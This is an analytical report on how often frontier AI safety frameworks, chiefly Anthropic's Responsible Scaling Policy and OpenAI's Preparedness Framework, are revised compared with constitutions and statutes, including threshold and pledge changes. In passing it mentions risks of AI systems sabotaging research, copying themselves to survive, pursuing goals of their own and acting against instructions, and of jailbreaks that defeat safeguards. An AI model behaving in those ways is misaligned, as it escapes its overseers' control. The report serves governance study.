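# How often frontier AI safety frameworks are revised, compared with laws, regulations and technical standards

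## Safety frameworks, codified rules and how to count revisions

A frontier AI safety framework is a document in which a developer of highly capable AI models explains how it will test them for severe dangers, such as help with making biological weapons, and what protections it will add as those dangers grow. Companies began publishing these frameworks voluntarily in 2023 and have since revised them at very different rates. Laws, regulations and technical standards also change, usually through slower and more public procedures. People disagree about what a voluntary framework is worth. Frequent revision may mean that a company is learning from a fast-moving technology, or that its framework stops constraining it once compliance becomes burdensome. Both interpretations rely on a count of revisions, which depends on choices that are easy to get wrong.

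### What a framework contains

In December 2023 OpenAI (2023), the company behind ChatGPT, published an early safety framework, the Preparedness Framework (Beta). It covered four areas of risk: cyberattacks, weapons (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), persuasion, and the ability of a model to act on its own. For each area OpenAI described four levels, from "low" to "critical", based on what a model can do. In cybersecurity, a model that saved attackers more than half their time on key tasks would rate "medium". A model that could find and demonstrate valuable attacks on well-defended targets without human help would rate "high". OpenAI would test each model with and without its safeguards. If a model still rated above "medium" with the safeguards on, OpenAI could not release it, and if it still rated above "high", OpenAI could not develop it further.

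A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a framework calls for stronger safeguards. If a model reaches the threshold, the company must have those safeguards in place or stop. Most of the safeguards either protect the model's weights (the files of numbers that make up a trained model) from theft or limit what users can get the model to do.

Not every framework follows this pattern. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compared the twelve frameworks that companies had published by December 2025. That month's edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) lists capability thresholds in nine of them and conditions for halting development in eight. All twelve contain a passage about updating the framework. OpenAI explained in its first version that its thresholds were "speculative" and that research would refine them. G42, a technology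 company in the United Arab Emirates, must add a more advanced threshold to its framework whenever one of its models reaches an existing one. Companies planned from the start to revise these texts, so the fact that a company has revised its framework shows very little by itself.

METR had introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published the first framework that September. The large push came from governments at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, where the United Kingdom and South Korea announced voluntary promises by leading AI companies, as AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records. Sixteen companies agreed to publish protocols for assessing and limiting severe risks, and four joined later. Twelve of the twenty had done so by December 2025, and METR's index, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, listed six that had not,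 including Mistral in France and Zhipu AI in China. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework dealt with AI that runs on devices. At Seoul, 27 nations also agreed to work on shared thresholds for severe risk, as the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks concludes AI Seoul Summit* records, while the companies wrote their own.

### Who can change the text

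Only a legislature can pass or amend a statute, and it must vote each time. A government agency issues regulations under powers that a statute gives it. The agency can revise a regulation, normally after publishing a draft and taking comments, and a court can strike down the result. A technical standard is a specification that a standards body, such as the International Organization for Standardization, adopts through expert committees and a ballot of its members. Standards are voluntary unless a law, a contract or a customer requires them.

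Statutes, regulations and technical standards are all codified instruments, meaning rule texts that someone outside the regulated company adopts by a formal procedure. The company can lobby legislators, comment on the draft or send an engineer to the standards committee, but it can't change the text on its own.

A company can revise its own safety framework. Under the version of Anthropic's framework in force in late 2025, the chief executive and a designated officer propose changes, and the board of directors approves them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust. At G42, an internal governance board proposes changes and an executive committee approves them. Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, takes advice from outside experts before its board can change the thresholds in its framework. The amount of scrutiny varies considerably across these procedures, but in all three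 the final decision is made within the company.

Two recent texts share features of both company safety frameworks and codified rules. California's Senate Bill 53 is a statute, but it requires large developers to write and publish their own frameworks, review them every year, and publish a justification within 30 days of any material change. A separate document that a developer publishes to comply is a compliance framework. It may exist alongside the developer's voluntary framework, and revisions to the two have to be counted separately. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI was written by outside authors, but its commitments apply only to companies that choose to sign it.

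A revision is a published change to the text of an instrument after its first version. Major revisions rewrite the structure or the core duties, while minor revisions change particular clauses within the existing structure. A revision of either size can tighten the text by adding to its demands, loosen it by reducing them, or clarify it by making the same demands easier to understand. Magic reserved the right to raise its thresholds if evidence showed that more capable models were safe. This would loosen its framework, because some models that had triggered the stricter treatment would no longer do so. G42 promised a further threshold with stronger safeguards, which would tighten its framework. Two companies could carry out these plans equally often and have the same revision rate, so the rate alone does not show whether a framework is becoming stricter.

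### The revision rate

The revision rate is a simple fraction:

revision rate = number of revisions ÷ years the instrument has existed

The method comes from the study of constitutions, where political scientists have counted amendments for decades. In *Toward a Theory of Constitutional Amendment*, Donald Lutz (1994) studied how the rate of amendment relates to a constitution's length and the difficulty of changing it. He examined every amendment to the constitutions of the 50 American states since 1776, then checked the patterns against 32 national constitutions. In *Constitutional Amendment Rules*, Dixon and Holden (2011) also measure amendments per year. They call the years in force "exposure", meaning the time during which an amendment could have happened.

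The US Constitution is a good example because everyone agrees on the text. It took effect in 1789 and has 27 amendments, but the states ratified the first ten, the Bill of Rights, together in 1791. Three ways of counting revisions give different rates for the 237 years to 2026.

| What counts as one revision | Revisions | Per year | Years per revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each amendment | 27 | 0.11 | 8.8 |
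| Each amendment, with the ten of 1791 as one | 18 | 0.08 | 13.2 |
| All amendments ratified in one calendar year | 16 | 0.07 | 14.8 |

The middle row is the fairest for most purposes. Grouping by calendar year also merges the two amendments of 1913 and the two of 1933, which the states ratified separately. History News Network's figure of one amendment every 13.5 years excludes the Bill of Rights.

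An interval is the time between one version and the next, measured in days for safety frameworks and in years for constitutions. The average interval can mislead, because amendments come in bursts. The United States ratified three amendments after the Civil War, between 1865 and 1870, and then none for 43 years. The dates come from Dorf on Law's *Explaining the Rarity of Constitutional Amendments* (2015), except for the Eleventh Amendment, whose date is corrected from 1797 to 1795, when enough states had ratified it. Counting by calendar year, the mean interval from 1789 to 1992 is 12.7 years, but the median is five, because a few very long gaps raise the mean. Dixon and Holden found the same unevenness in the American states, where amendment counts varied too widely to fit a standard statistical model that assumes random events occur at a steady rate.

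The mean and median above cover only completed intervals, so they leave out the 34 years since the latest amendment, in 1992. That gap is already longer than all but two of the completed intervals. Statisticians call such an interval right-censored, meaning that it has lasted at least this long and its end date is still unknown. *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, 2007) covers 792 constitutional systems, 192 of which were still in force when its data ended. Leaving those 192 out would have made constitutions look shorter-lived than they are, so the paper's method counts the years each one had already lasted.

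The revision rate includes the time since the last version because its denominator runs up to the present. Intervals between versions leave that time out, so it needs to be reported alongside them. For a framework that a company has never revised, the time since publication is the only interval.

A low revision rate also does not prove that a text is hard to change. *The World's Most Difficult Constitution to Amend?*, an essay in the *California Law Review*, reports that the United States came out hardest in Lutz's ranking of national constitutions by difficulty of amendment. Japan ranked as easier, yet it has not amended its constitution since the document took effect in 1947. Researchers still disagree about how much the formal rules matter. In *Constitutional Rigidity and Amendment Rate*, George Tsebelis disputes an analysis of 790 constitutions by Tom Ginsburg and James Melton that found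 no significant effect of amendment rules. He argues that strict rules keep amendments few or small, whereas under lenient rules the outcome depends on what the people in charge want. If that holds for companies too, a framework that management can rewrite at will may still go unchanged for years.

### Four ways to miscount

Published estimates of how often American state constitutions are amended differ widely. The *California Law Review* essay puts the average rate at five times the federal rate, while Dixon and Holden report an average of 1.37 amendments a year, about twelve times the federal rate in the first row of the table. The two figures are presumably based on different sets of constitutions and years. Estimates for safety frameworks leave more room for such differences because the frameworks have shorter histories and developers publish them less consistently.

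Version numbers can mislead about the size of a revision because the author of a text picks them. OpenAI followed its "Beta" with a "Version 2", and companies have no set rule for when a change deserves a new whole number rather than a decimal. Constitutions have the same problem. Elkins and colleagues point out that South Korea has overhauled its constitution through "amendments", while Afghanistan in 1990 made minor changes and called the result a new constitution. When they compared texts across 92 features, replacement constitutions correlated with their predecessors at 0.53, and constitutions after a year of amendments at 0.98, so the labels are generally informative. For any single document, though, it is safer to judge whether a revision was major or minor by comparing the old and new texts.

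Bundling also distorts the count, because one new version can contain a single correction or thirty separate changes. The essay in the *California Law Review* describes a marked slowdown in amendments to the US Constitution, with fifteen in the first third of its life, seven in the second and five in the last. (Dividing 1789 to 2022 into equal thirds actually gives thirteen, eight and six.) If the Bill of Rights is counted as one event, the essay's own series becomes six, seven and five, which shows almost no slowdown. Dorf on Law excluded the Bill of Rights and found about one amendment every 13 years both before and after 1937.

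Procedural rules can also increase the number of amendments. Some American states limit each amendment to a single subject, so a reform that covers several subjects requires several amendments. Companies face no such rule and can put a stricter threshold, a deleted promise and a spelling correction into the same release. Tsebelis treats all the amendments of one year as a single "amendment event" and sorts amendments by significance. The equivalent for a framework is to count each release once and classify the changes in it separately, so that if a release tightens one clause and loosens another, both changes are recorded.

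Some edits are made without a new version number. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) is a web page first dated 21 May 2024, with a note that officials added further companies on 7 February 2025. It has no version number, and without the note few readers would know that it had changed. OpenAI called its first framework a "living document" and planned frequent updates to parts of it, which leaves room for unnumbered edits but doesn't show that any were made. Microsoft promised to publish updates to its framework "where appropriate", which allows for changes that are never made public. The EU code asks its signatories for a version number, a date and a changelog that explains each update. Where a company keeps no such log, edits can only be counted by comparing saved copies of the page, which gives a minimum count.

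Differences in age cause the largest error when comparing revision rates. The oldest safety frameworks are a little over three years old, while many of the statutes and standards that people compare them with are at least fifty. Texts change at different rates as they age. Elkins and colleagues found that about 7 percent of constitutions last less than two years, and that the risk of replacement peaks at around ten years and again at around thirty-five. Dixon and Holden cite evidence that countries amend older constitutions more often than newer ones. The US Constitution, by contrast, was amended more often at first. If the Bill of Rights counts as one event, the rate over the first three years was 0.33 a year, more than four times the lifetime rate counted the same way. If its ten amendments are counted separately, the early rate was 3.3 a year, about 29 times the corresponding lifetime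 rate.

The remedy is to compare instruments over the same number of years after adoption. A framework from September 2023 has completed three years, so it should be compared with the first three years of a fifty-year-old statute. This discards most of the statute's history and leaves few revisions to count for either instrument. Over three years, one additional revision raises the rate by a third of a revision a year. Differences of that size between two companies, or between a company and a statute, are too small to support much interpretation.

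## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic has published nine versions of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, since September 2023. Early versions grouped the safeguards required at its capability thresholds into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. When it announced version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) recalled that it had defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined until it better understood what more capable models could do. The first version also committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. The research institute GovAI, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, finds these elements in every version up to 2.2. Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitment to pause in February 2026.

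### Eight revisions in three years

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has a changelog that gives the date and a summary of every version, with enough detail to classify most of the revisions by direction.

| Version | In force from | Days since previous version | Size | Direction | Deciding clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 Sept 2023 | – | – | – | – |
| 2.0 | 15 Oct 2024 | 392 | Major | Mixed | Full evaluations every six months instead of three; new threshold for AI research |
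| 2.1 | 31 Mar 2025 | 167 | Minor | Mixed | New weapons threshold; no more promise to define the next level's evaluations in advance |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | 44 | Minor | Loosening | ASL-3 security no longer covers sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0 | 24 Feb 2026 | 286 | Major | Mixed, looser at the core | End of the unilateral pledge; new duty to publish Risk Reports |
| 3.1 | 2 Apr 2026 | 37 | Minor | Mostly clarifying | One of two readings of the research threshold ruled out |
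| 3.2 | 29 Apr 2026 | 27 | Minor | Tightening | Trust can request external reviews and must approve the reviewers |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | 27 | Minor | Unclear | New wording of the threshold for novel weapons |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | 43 | Minor | Mixed | Fewer staff receive unredacted reports; new duty to disclose redactions |

The mean interval between versions is 128 days and the median is 43.5. The two differ so much because Anthropic first revised the policy after 392 days, but made four small revisions in the 134 days after version 3.0. It made no revisions in the policy's first year, three in the second and five in the third. Up to 5 December 2026, Anthropic revised the policy an average of 2.5 times a year, or 0.6 times counting only major revisions. The higher figure counts a change to one footnote in May 2025 the same as the complete rewrite nine months later.

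Version 3.4 appears to be the latest. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) still treated it as the current policy on 12 November 2026. A press report of a "version 2.2" in October 2026 conflicts with the changelog, which lists version 2.2 as the May 2025 revision. If the policy has not been revised since version 3.4, the current interval is 150 days, longer than five of the eight completed intervals.

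Two of the classifications need explanation. In version 3.3, Anthropic rewrote its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons "to better track the threat model of concern", but that wording doesn't make clear whether models will now reach the threshold earlier or later. Version 3.1 is harder to classify because Anthropic described it in two ways. On its policy page, Anthropic (2026) called the changes minor and wrote that neither of the two main updates significantly altered the substance. Based on that page alone, the version would count as a pure clarification. In the changelog, Anthropic used similar language but added that the new threshold definition "involves some substantive changes" to match its original intent. The changelog also lists a change to the handling of internal feedback on Risk Reports, which isn't one of the two main updates on the policy page.

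Version 3.4 keeps the approval procedure of late 2025. The board must consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the company's directors, but can approve changes without its agreement. Anthropic must publish the new version on or before the day it takes effect and record the differences in the changelog. The procedure includes no notice period or public comment. Version 3.2 gave the trust a veto over who reviews Anthropic's Risk Reports, but not over the policy itself.

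### The shortfalls of the first year

When Anthropic published version 2.0 in October 2024, it also reviewed how well it had kept to version 1.0. Anthropic reported four shortfalls:

- It finished its latest round of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline.
- It replaced the placeholder tasks that the policy specified for testing autonomy without revising the policy, which one reading of the text required.
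- Some evaluations left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts.
- In one domain it had not designed the tests to establish the required sixfold safety buffer, the margin between the models it had tested and the level of concern.

Anthropic judged that all four missed requirements posed minimal risk, and they do look small. It dealt with three of them partly by rewriting the requirement. It doubled the evaluation interval from three months to six, arguing that the shorter one had pushed teams to test often rather than thoroughly. It used the new text to resolve the ambiguity about the autonomy tasks. It also replaced the sixfold buffer with a general duty to estimate informally how further scaling would affect a model's abilities, because the science could not yet support a precise margin. For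 the missing techniques, it left the rule alone and changed its practice, tracking such gaps systematically.

It is unclear whether the rewriting was justified. The deadline was a poor one if it led to rushed tests, and Anthropic disclosed its own failures when no outsider could have forced it to. But a three-day delay is weak evidence that the deadline needed to be three months longer. A regulator that found the same problem could have granted a one-time extension without changing the rule.

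Version 2.0 tightened other parts of the policy by adding a threshold for models that can significantly advance AI development, requiring internal critique and outside expert input on the company's assessments, and introducing reports on each model's capabilities and safeguards. It also loosened some requirements. Early signs that a model could copy itself and survive on its own would have automatically triggered stronger safeguards under version 1.0, but only prompted more evaluation and faster preparation under version 2.0. Anthropic also removed a commitment to protect ASL-2 models against distillation, in which someone trains a copy from a model's answers.

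In version 2.0, Anthropic replaced its prespecified tests with a requirement to make an affirmative case that a model is far enough from each threshold. Anthropic explained that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve them in advance. Since then, it has been able to change a test without revising the policy. A less detailed framework needs fewer revisions, so its revision rate falls even if the company's practice changes as fast as before.

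### Two obligations that fell due in May 2025

Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, the first time it had moved models up a level. Its later account gives only the month, but the commonly cited date is 22 May, which would be eight days after version 2.2 took effect.

Version 2.2 changed a footnote about which insiders the ASL-3 Security Standard excludes. The standard is a set of protections against the theft of model weights, and it has always excluded some attackers as too difficult to stop. Until 14 May 2025, the only insiders it explicitly excluded were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", such as an expert employee working for a foreign intelligence service. Version 2.2 excluded all state-compromised insiders and, separately, all sophisticated insiders, so the standard no longer had to protect against a skilled engineer who decided alone to steal the weights.

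Anthropic explained in the changelog that the biological and chemical danger at this level comes from many people using a model without its safeguards, which is more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak (a prompt that defeats the safeguards for any question) than through theft. It added that few employees could steal a model. For the threshold on automated AI research, the concern was sabotage by the AI system itself, which does not require theft.

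The argument is reasonable, but the timing makes it harder to accept at face value. It does not depend on any discovery made in May 2025, so Anthropic could have made the same case when it rewrote the security standard the previous October. A 2.x version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to deploy a model past a threshold only after implementing the ASL-3 safeguards and carrying out a follow-up assessment. The definition of those safeguards therefore determined whether it could release its next model. It is unknown whether Anthropic would have failed the older standard, but if it would have passed, it had little reason to change the footnote that month.

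A promise that Anthropic dropped in version 2.1 would have come due at about the same time. The company had promised to define evaluations for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below, so its first ASL-3 models would have required evaluations for ASL-4. On 31 March 2025 Anthropic announced that it was dropping this commitment, saying that capability thresholds do not come in neat levels. It promised instead to reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

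In version 2.1, Anthropic replaced its promise with a vaguer one, but it also did part of the work it had promised. It added a threshold for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state weapons programmes. It also split the threshold for AI research into two, one for automating the work of entry-level researchers and one for dramatically speeding up AI progress, and set out the safeguards each required. Version 2.2 had no comparable additions.

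### The end of the unilateral pledge

Until February 2026, the policy opened with a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that "keep risks below acceptable levels". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) both include this commitment, which did not depend on what other companies did.

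Version 3.0 ended that, and Anthropic now sets out two lists of safeguards for each threshold. The first contains its own plans, which it expects to carry out whatever its competitors do. The second contains recommendations for the whole industry, but Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". To protect model weights from theft by well-resourced attackers, for example, it recommends that the industry adopt security roughly at "SL4", the fourth of five levels defined by the research organisation RAND.

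Anthropic gave three reasons for the change. First, its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests were too weak to show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial hadn't settled the matter, partly because stronger models were available by the time such studies finished. Second, governments had moved more slowly than the company had hoped. Third, the safeguards for the highest levels might be impossible for one company to build alone. RAND describes its top security level as "currently not possible" and thinks reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies.

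These reasons rest on an argument about competition. If a careful developer stops and the others carry on, the least careful developers set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research on the strongest models. Anthropic acknowledges in version 3.4 that "this situation has not yet arisen". It gave up the pledge because it expected to face the problem and preferred to restructure the policy before reaching the higher levels. It had considered defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 so that compliance would be easy, but rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy. That option would have kept the pledge in name only, so changing the policy openly was more honest, although Anthropic still changed the rule when it was about to become hard to follow.

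The rule was close to applying. Two weeks earlier, on 10 February 2026, Anthropic had announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower of the two thresholds for AI research, but added that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgements than it would like. If the model had crossed that threshold, version 2.2 would have required Anthropic to make an affirmative case that it had identified and mitigated the main risks from a model pursuing goals of its own. Anthropic published a report on sabotage risks anyway, as it had promised to do for its strongest models.

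The new version also added a requirement for Anthropic to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, explaining whether the benefits of its models justify their risks. If Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that competitors pose the same risks anyway, the board and the trust must both explicitly approve the report. When a model crosses the threshold for automated research and Anthropic has removed important information from the public report, an outside organisation must review the report.

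Version 3.0 replaced a limit on Anthropic's conduct with duties to explain it, and these duties have some effect. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the company's first such report did not adequately support its finding of very low risk. That conclusion is embarrassing for Anthropic and gives it an incentive to do better, but under the earlier pledge, a failure to show that risks were acceptable would have been a reason not to deploy.

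Later revisions tightened some of these reporting duties and loosened others. Version 3.4 requires Anthropic to disclose every redaction in the public report, which it was already doing. Anthropic previously had to share the unredacted report with all staff who held regular clearance. It now has to share it with at least 200 employees, while the rest see a lightly redacted version. The company cited its growth and the sensitivity of some of the material as reasons for this change. Each report may now also describe the situation as of a date up to 30 days before publication, so a model that enters internal use after that date can be left for the next report.

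### Rewording the threshold for automated research

Anthropic changed its threshold for automated AI research twice in 2026, and four months after the second change it declared the threshold met. Version 3.0 applied to AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the pace at which AI capabilities improve or the productivity of researchers. Anthropic specified in version 3.1 that it meant the pace of improvement.

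Doubling the pace of AI progress takes considerably more than doubling researchers' productivity. Version 3.4 contains an example in which computing power triples in a normal year and algorithms become three times as efficient, a ninefold gain overall. Two normal years bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9), so the pace has doubled when a single year brings that much. If AI doubles researchers' productivity, and algorithms then make two years' progress in one (3 × 3 = 9) while computing power still triples, the gain is 27-fold (3 × 9), equal to a year and a half of normal progress. On these assumptions, researchers would have to become three times as productive for the pace to double. Someone who thought version 3.0 referred to productivity would have expected Anthropic to reach the threshold much earlier.

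Version 3.4 dealt with another case, in which AI tools might be making research much faster than it would otherwise be while overall progress stays level because other sources of progress are declining. Anthropic decided that this would not meet the threshold, which is meant to catch the start of a runaway acceleration, since the trend might simply continue. The July text also requires the current pace to be double both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has observed without such help over at least three generations of models. It must be plausible that automation accounts for much of the doubling, and likely that the trend will lead to further acceleration.

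That version took effect on 8 July 2026. Anthropic first applied the new wording in its next *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, which assessed its models as of 15 July, a week after the change. Anthropic disclosed the updated threshold in a section near the beginning of the report. Mowshowitz observed in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the definitions had gone from simple statements to more specific ones.

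The report put the acceleration at "less than a factor of 2", as Zinner quotes it. METR, which had seen the private version, calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's own figures. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from these models was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking that the models had not.

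Anthropic's position then changed within about two weeks. In its prospectus of 26 October for a planned public share sale, the company stated that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. In an amended version of 2 November, it warned that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In a further amendment on 10 November, it announced that it had met the threshold. It gave its overall pace of progress and its expectations for later models as the basis, not the observed behaviour of existing ones. A day earlier, in the technical report on its new model Claude Mythos 5.2, it had written that this model did not meet the threshold, though with some uncertainty. The two statements are compatible because the policy applies should Anthropic "observe or expect" a doubling.

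Outside estimates from the same days are consistent with this. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably accounted for most of the acceleration. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, compared these findings with the July wording and concluded on 6 November that Anthropic had already crossed the line. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study and had not seen the unredacted report. Outsiders cannot fully check Anthropic's determination because the company removed most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses. According to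 Zinner, the missing material includes Anthropic's forecasts for future models.

The wording of version 3.0 would probably not have given a different result in November. It is narrower than the earlier text in most respects, so a company that meets it would very likely have met the earlier text as well.

The answer could have been different in July, when the factor was 1.97 and almost any change in the definition would have decided whether the threshold was met. In the example above, a productivity threshold would have been met at 1.5 times the normal pace, provided that AI was responsible. The baseline matters too. Progress sped up in 2025, and Anthropic was fairly confident that most of this came from causes other than AI. Compared with 2018 to 2024, the pace in July 2026 had probably more than doubled. But version 3.0 was also about what AI could do, so a speed-up from larger computers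 or more staff might not have counted. The rewording may have delayed the determination by some months, but it is unlikely to have prevented it.

Anthropic declared the threshold met based on a forecast, which is also evidence against the suspicion that it changed the threshold to avoid meeting it. However, the declaration came in a prospectus, where securities law punishes misleading omissions, and Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

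By the summer of 2026, crossing the threshold mattered less, because the February rewrite had removed most of the consequences before Anthropic adjusted the threshold twice. Under version 3.4, crossing it no longer obliges Anthropic to have a fixed set of safeguards ready before it continues. It does make external review compulsory for heavily redacted reports, though METR was already reviewing the August report, and it triggers certain commitments that depend on competitors.

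### Goals that change outside the policy

Since version 3.0, Anthropic has kept many of its concrete plans in a separate document, the Frontier Safety Roadmap. Anthropic describes the plans as public goals on which it will grade itself, not as hard commitments. The policy requires Anthropic to maintain the Roadmap, share it with the board, the trust and all full-time employees, and publish a redacted version, but it doesn't require the board to approve changes. Anthropic promises only to "strive to avoid" making a goal less ambitious simply because the company can't achieve it, and to report changes and missed goals in its Risk Reports.

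Anthropic has updated the Roadmap at least twice. On 2 April 2026, the day version 3.1 took effect, it announced that it had achieved two goals by launching a set of ambitious security research projects and finishing an internal report on how changes to its data retention could improve its safeguards. It replaced the first goal with more detailed goals for the projects.

The second update came on 19 October. In February Anthropic had set a goal of finding jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it completed this goal on 6 October, almost three months early, after building an automated system and comparing it with the bounties it ran between April and September. The goal covered only the filters against chemical and biological weapons, whereas the corresponding line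 in version 3.4 covers the company's deployment safeguards in general and calls for better results than the bounty's. The October Roadmap also includes a new plan to publish a policy framework on the speed of AI development, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reported.

These updates did not loosen anything, since Anthropic retired goals after meeting them. But the revision count is less informative because it excludes changes to the Roadmap, which a reader following only the version numbers would miss. If the Roadmap counted as part of the framework, the latest revision would be 47 days old instead of 150.

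### The release pause of November 2026

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). It had also postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026), the company was moving more than 100 technical employees from capabilities work to projects including alignment, and the delay did not follow any particular incident. Models already on sale remained available.

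The pause came 20 days after the company declared the research threshold met. Whether the policy required it depends on version 3.4, which makes delay compulsory in two situations. In the first, Anthropic has a model past the research threshold, or is about to have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow. It must then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. In the second, every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument. Anthropic must then match their precautions before it continues.

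The November determination arguably satisfies the first half of the first condition. Both conditions also require strong evidence about competitors, and Anthropic has not justified the pause under either one. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the essay in which Anthropic's chief executive announced these measures, describes them as voluntary and unilateral. They are consistent with version 3.1 of the policy, in which the company clarified that it is free to pause even when the policy does not require it.

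Versions 1.0 to 2.2 might have required a pause, because they barred Anthropic from continuing past a threshold without adequate safeguards, and Anthropic itself said that one company might be unable to achieve the safeguards for the highest levels. Much would have depended on how Anthropic defined ASL-4, which it never fully did. Ending such a pause early would have meant breaking the policy or revising it in public, whereas version 3.4 lets Anthropic resume releases whenever it chooses without changing the policy. Amodei writes that the company hopes to formalise its new measures over time, and making them part of the policy would take another revision.

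## OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, 2023 to 2026

OpenAI has revised its safety framework once. It published the Preparedness Framework (Beta) on 18 December 2023 and version 2 on 15 April 2025, 484 days later. As of 5 December 2026, it has averaged 0.34 revisions a year, about a seventh of Anthropic's rate. Anthropic had made all eight of its revisions by the time its policy was as old as OpenAI's framework is now, so the difference in age doesn't explain the gap.

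The current interval between versions, at 599 days, is already longer than the completed one. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would rewrite the framework, but no third version appears to have come out by late November. OpenAI's *Safety* news page lists no new version between 7 October and 9 November, and the contents of the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (OpenAI, 2026), dated 17 November, still follow version 2's categories and risk levels. The Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 is a separate compliance framework, and when it came out OpenAI (2026) wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach.

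OpenAI's procedure for changing its framework is undemanding. The *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) required a team that wanted a change to submit the new wording with the evidence for and against it. The Safety Advisory Group, whose members the company's leadership appoints, assessed the proposal, and the chief executive or a delegate decided. Version 2, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), keeps the same decision-makers but no longer requires the evidence. The leadership can decide without the group, and the board can reverse changes, but they don't need its approval.

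Anthropic's board must approve every revision to its framework. OpenAI can change its framework more easily but has revised it much less often, which fits Tsebelis's argument about lenient amendment rules. In Version 2, OpenAI promises to review the framework at least once a year, but a review that led to no change would satisfy that promise, and OpenAI doesn't have to publish the result.

### The rewrite of April 2025

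Version 2 was a major revision. OpenAI changed the list of dangers it tests for, the levels it sorts them into and the test a model must pass before release.

| Subject | Beta, 2023 | Version 2, 2025 | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Tracked at four levels | Outside the framework | Loosening |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons; self-replication | Tracked | Research only | Loosening |
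| Choice of risks | Open list, including "unknown unknowns" | Five criteria, all required | Loosening |
| Risk levels | Low, medium, high, critical | High, Critical | Mostly clarifying |
| Critical level for automated AI research | Fully autonomous research | Superhuman researcher, or progress five times as fast | Loosening |
| Critical level for cyberattacks | Exploits "across all software projects" | Exploits in "many hardened real-world critical systems" | Tightening |
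| Models that act against instructions | One sentence, at "critical" | Safeguards for some internal use, at High | Tightening |
| Outside audits | Promised | Outside testing where OpenAI thinks it warranted | Loosening |
| Safety drills | At least yearly | Deprioritised | Loosening |
| Rivals' releases | No provision | Requirements can change | Loosening |

OpenAI published the new text right before releasing its o3 model, as Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* points out. The revision was already under way in February, when OpenAI (2025) announced, 67 days before publication, that it would publish a new version later that year.

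Mowshowitz also warned readers not to rely on the changelog because it was incomplete. Its twelve items omit at least two of the changes in the table: the weaker promise on audits and the new wording for cyberattacks.

Persuasion was prominent in the beta, where OpenAI's first worked example was a model that reached "high" by matching the influence of a "country-wide change agent". In version 2, OpenAI argued that persuasion does not fit its definition of severe harm (the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage). It also thought many of the problems it raises needed solutions from society at large. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists what would replace the category: the Model Spec (OpenAI's rules for how its models behave), restrictions on political campaigning with its products, and investigations of misuse.

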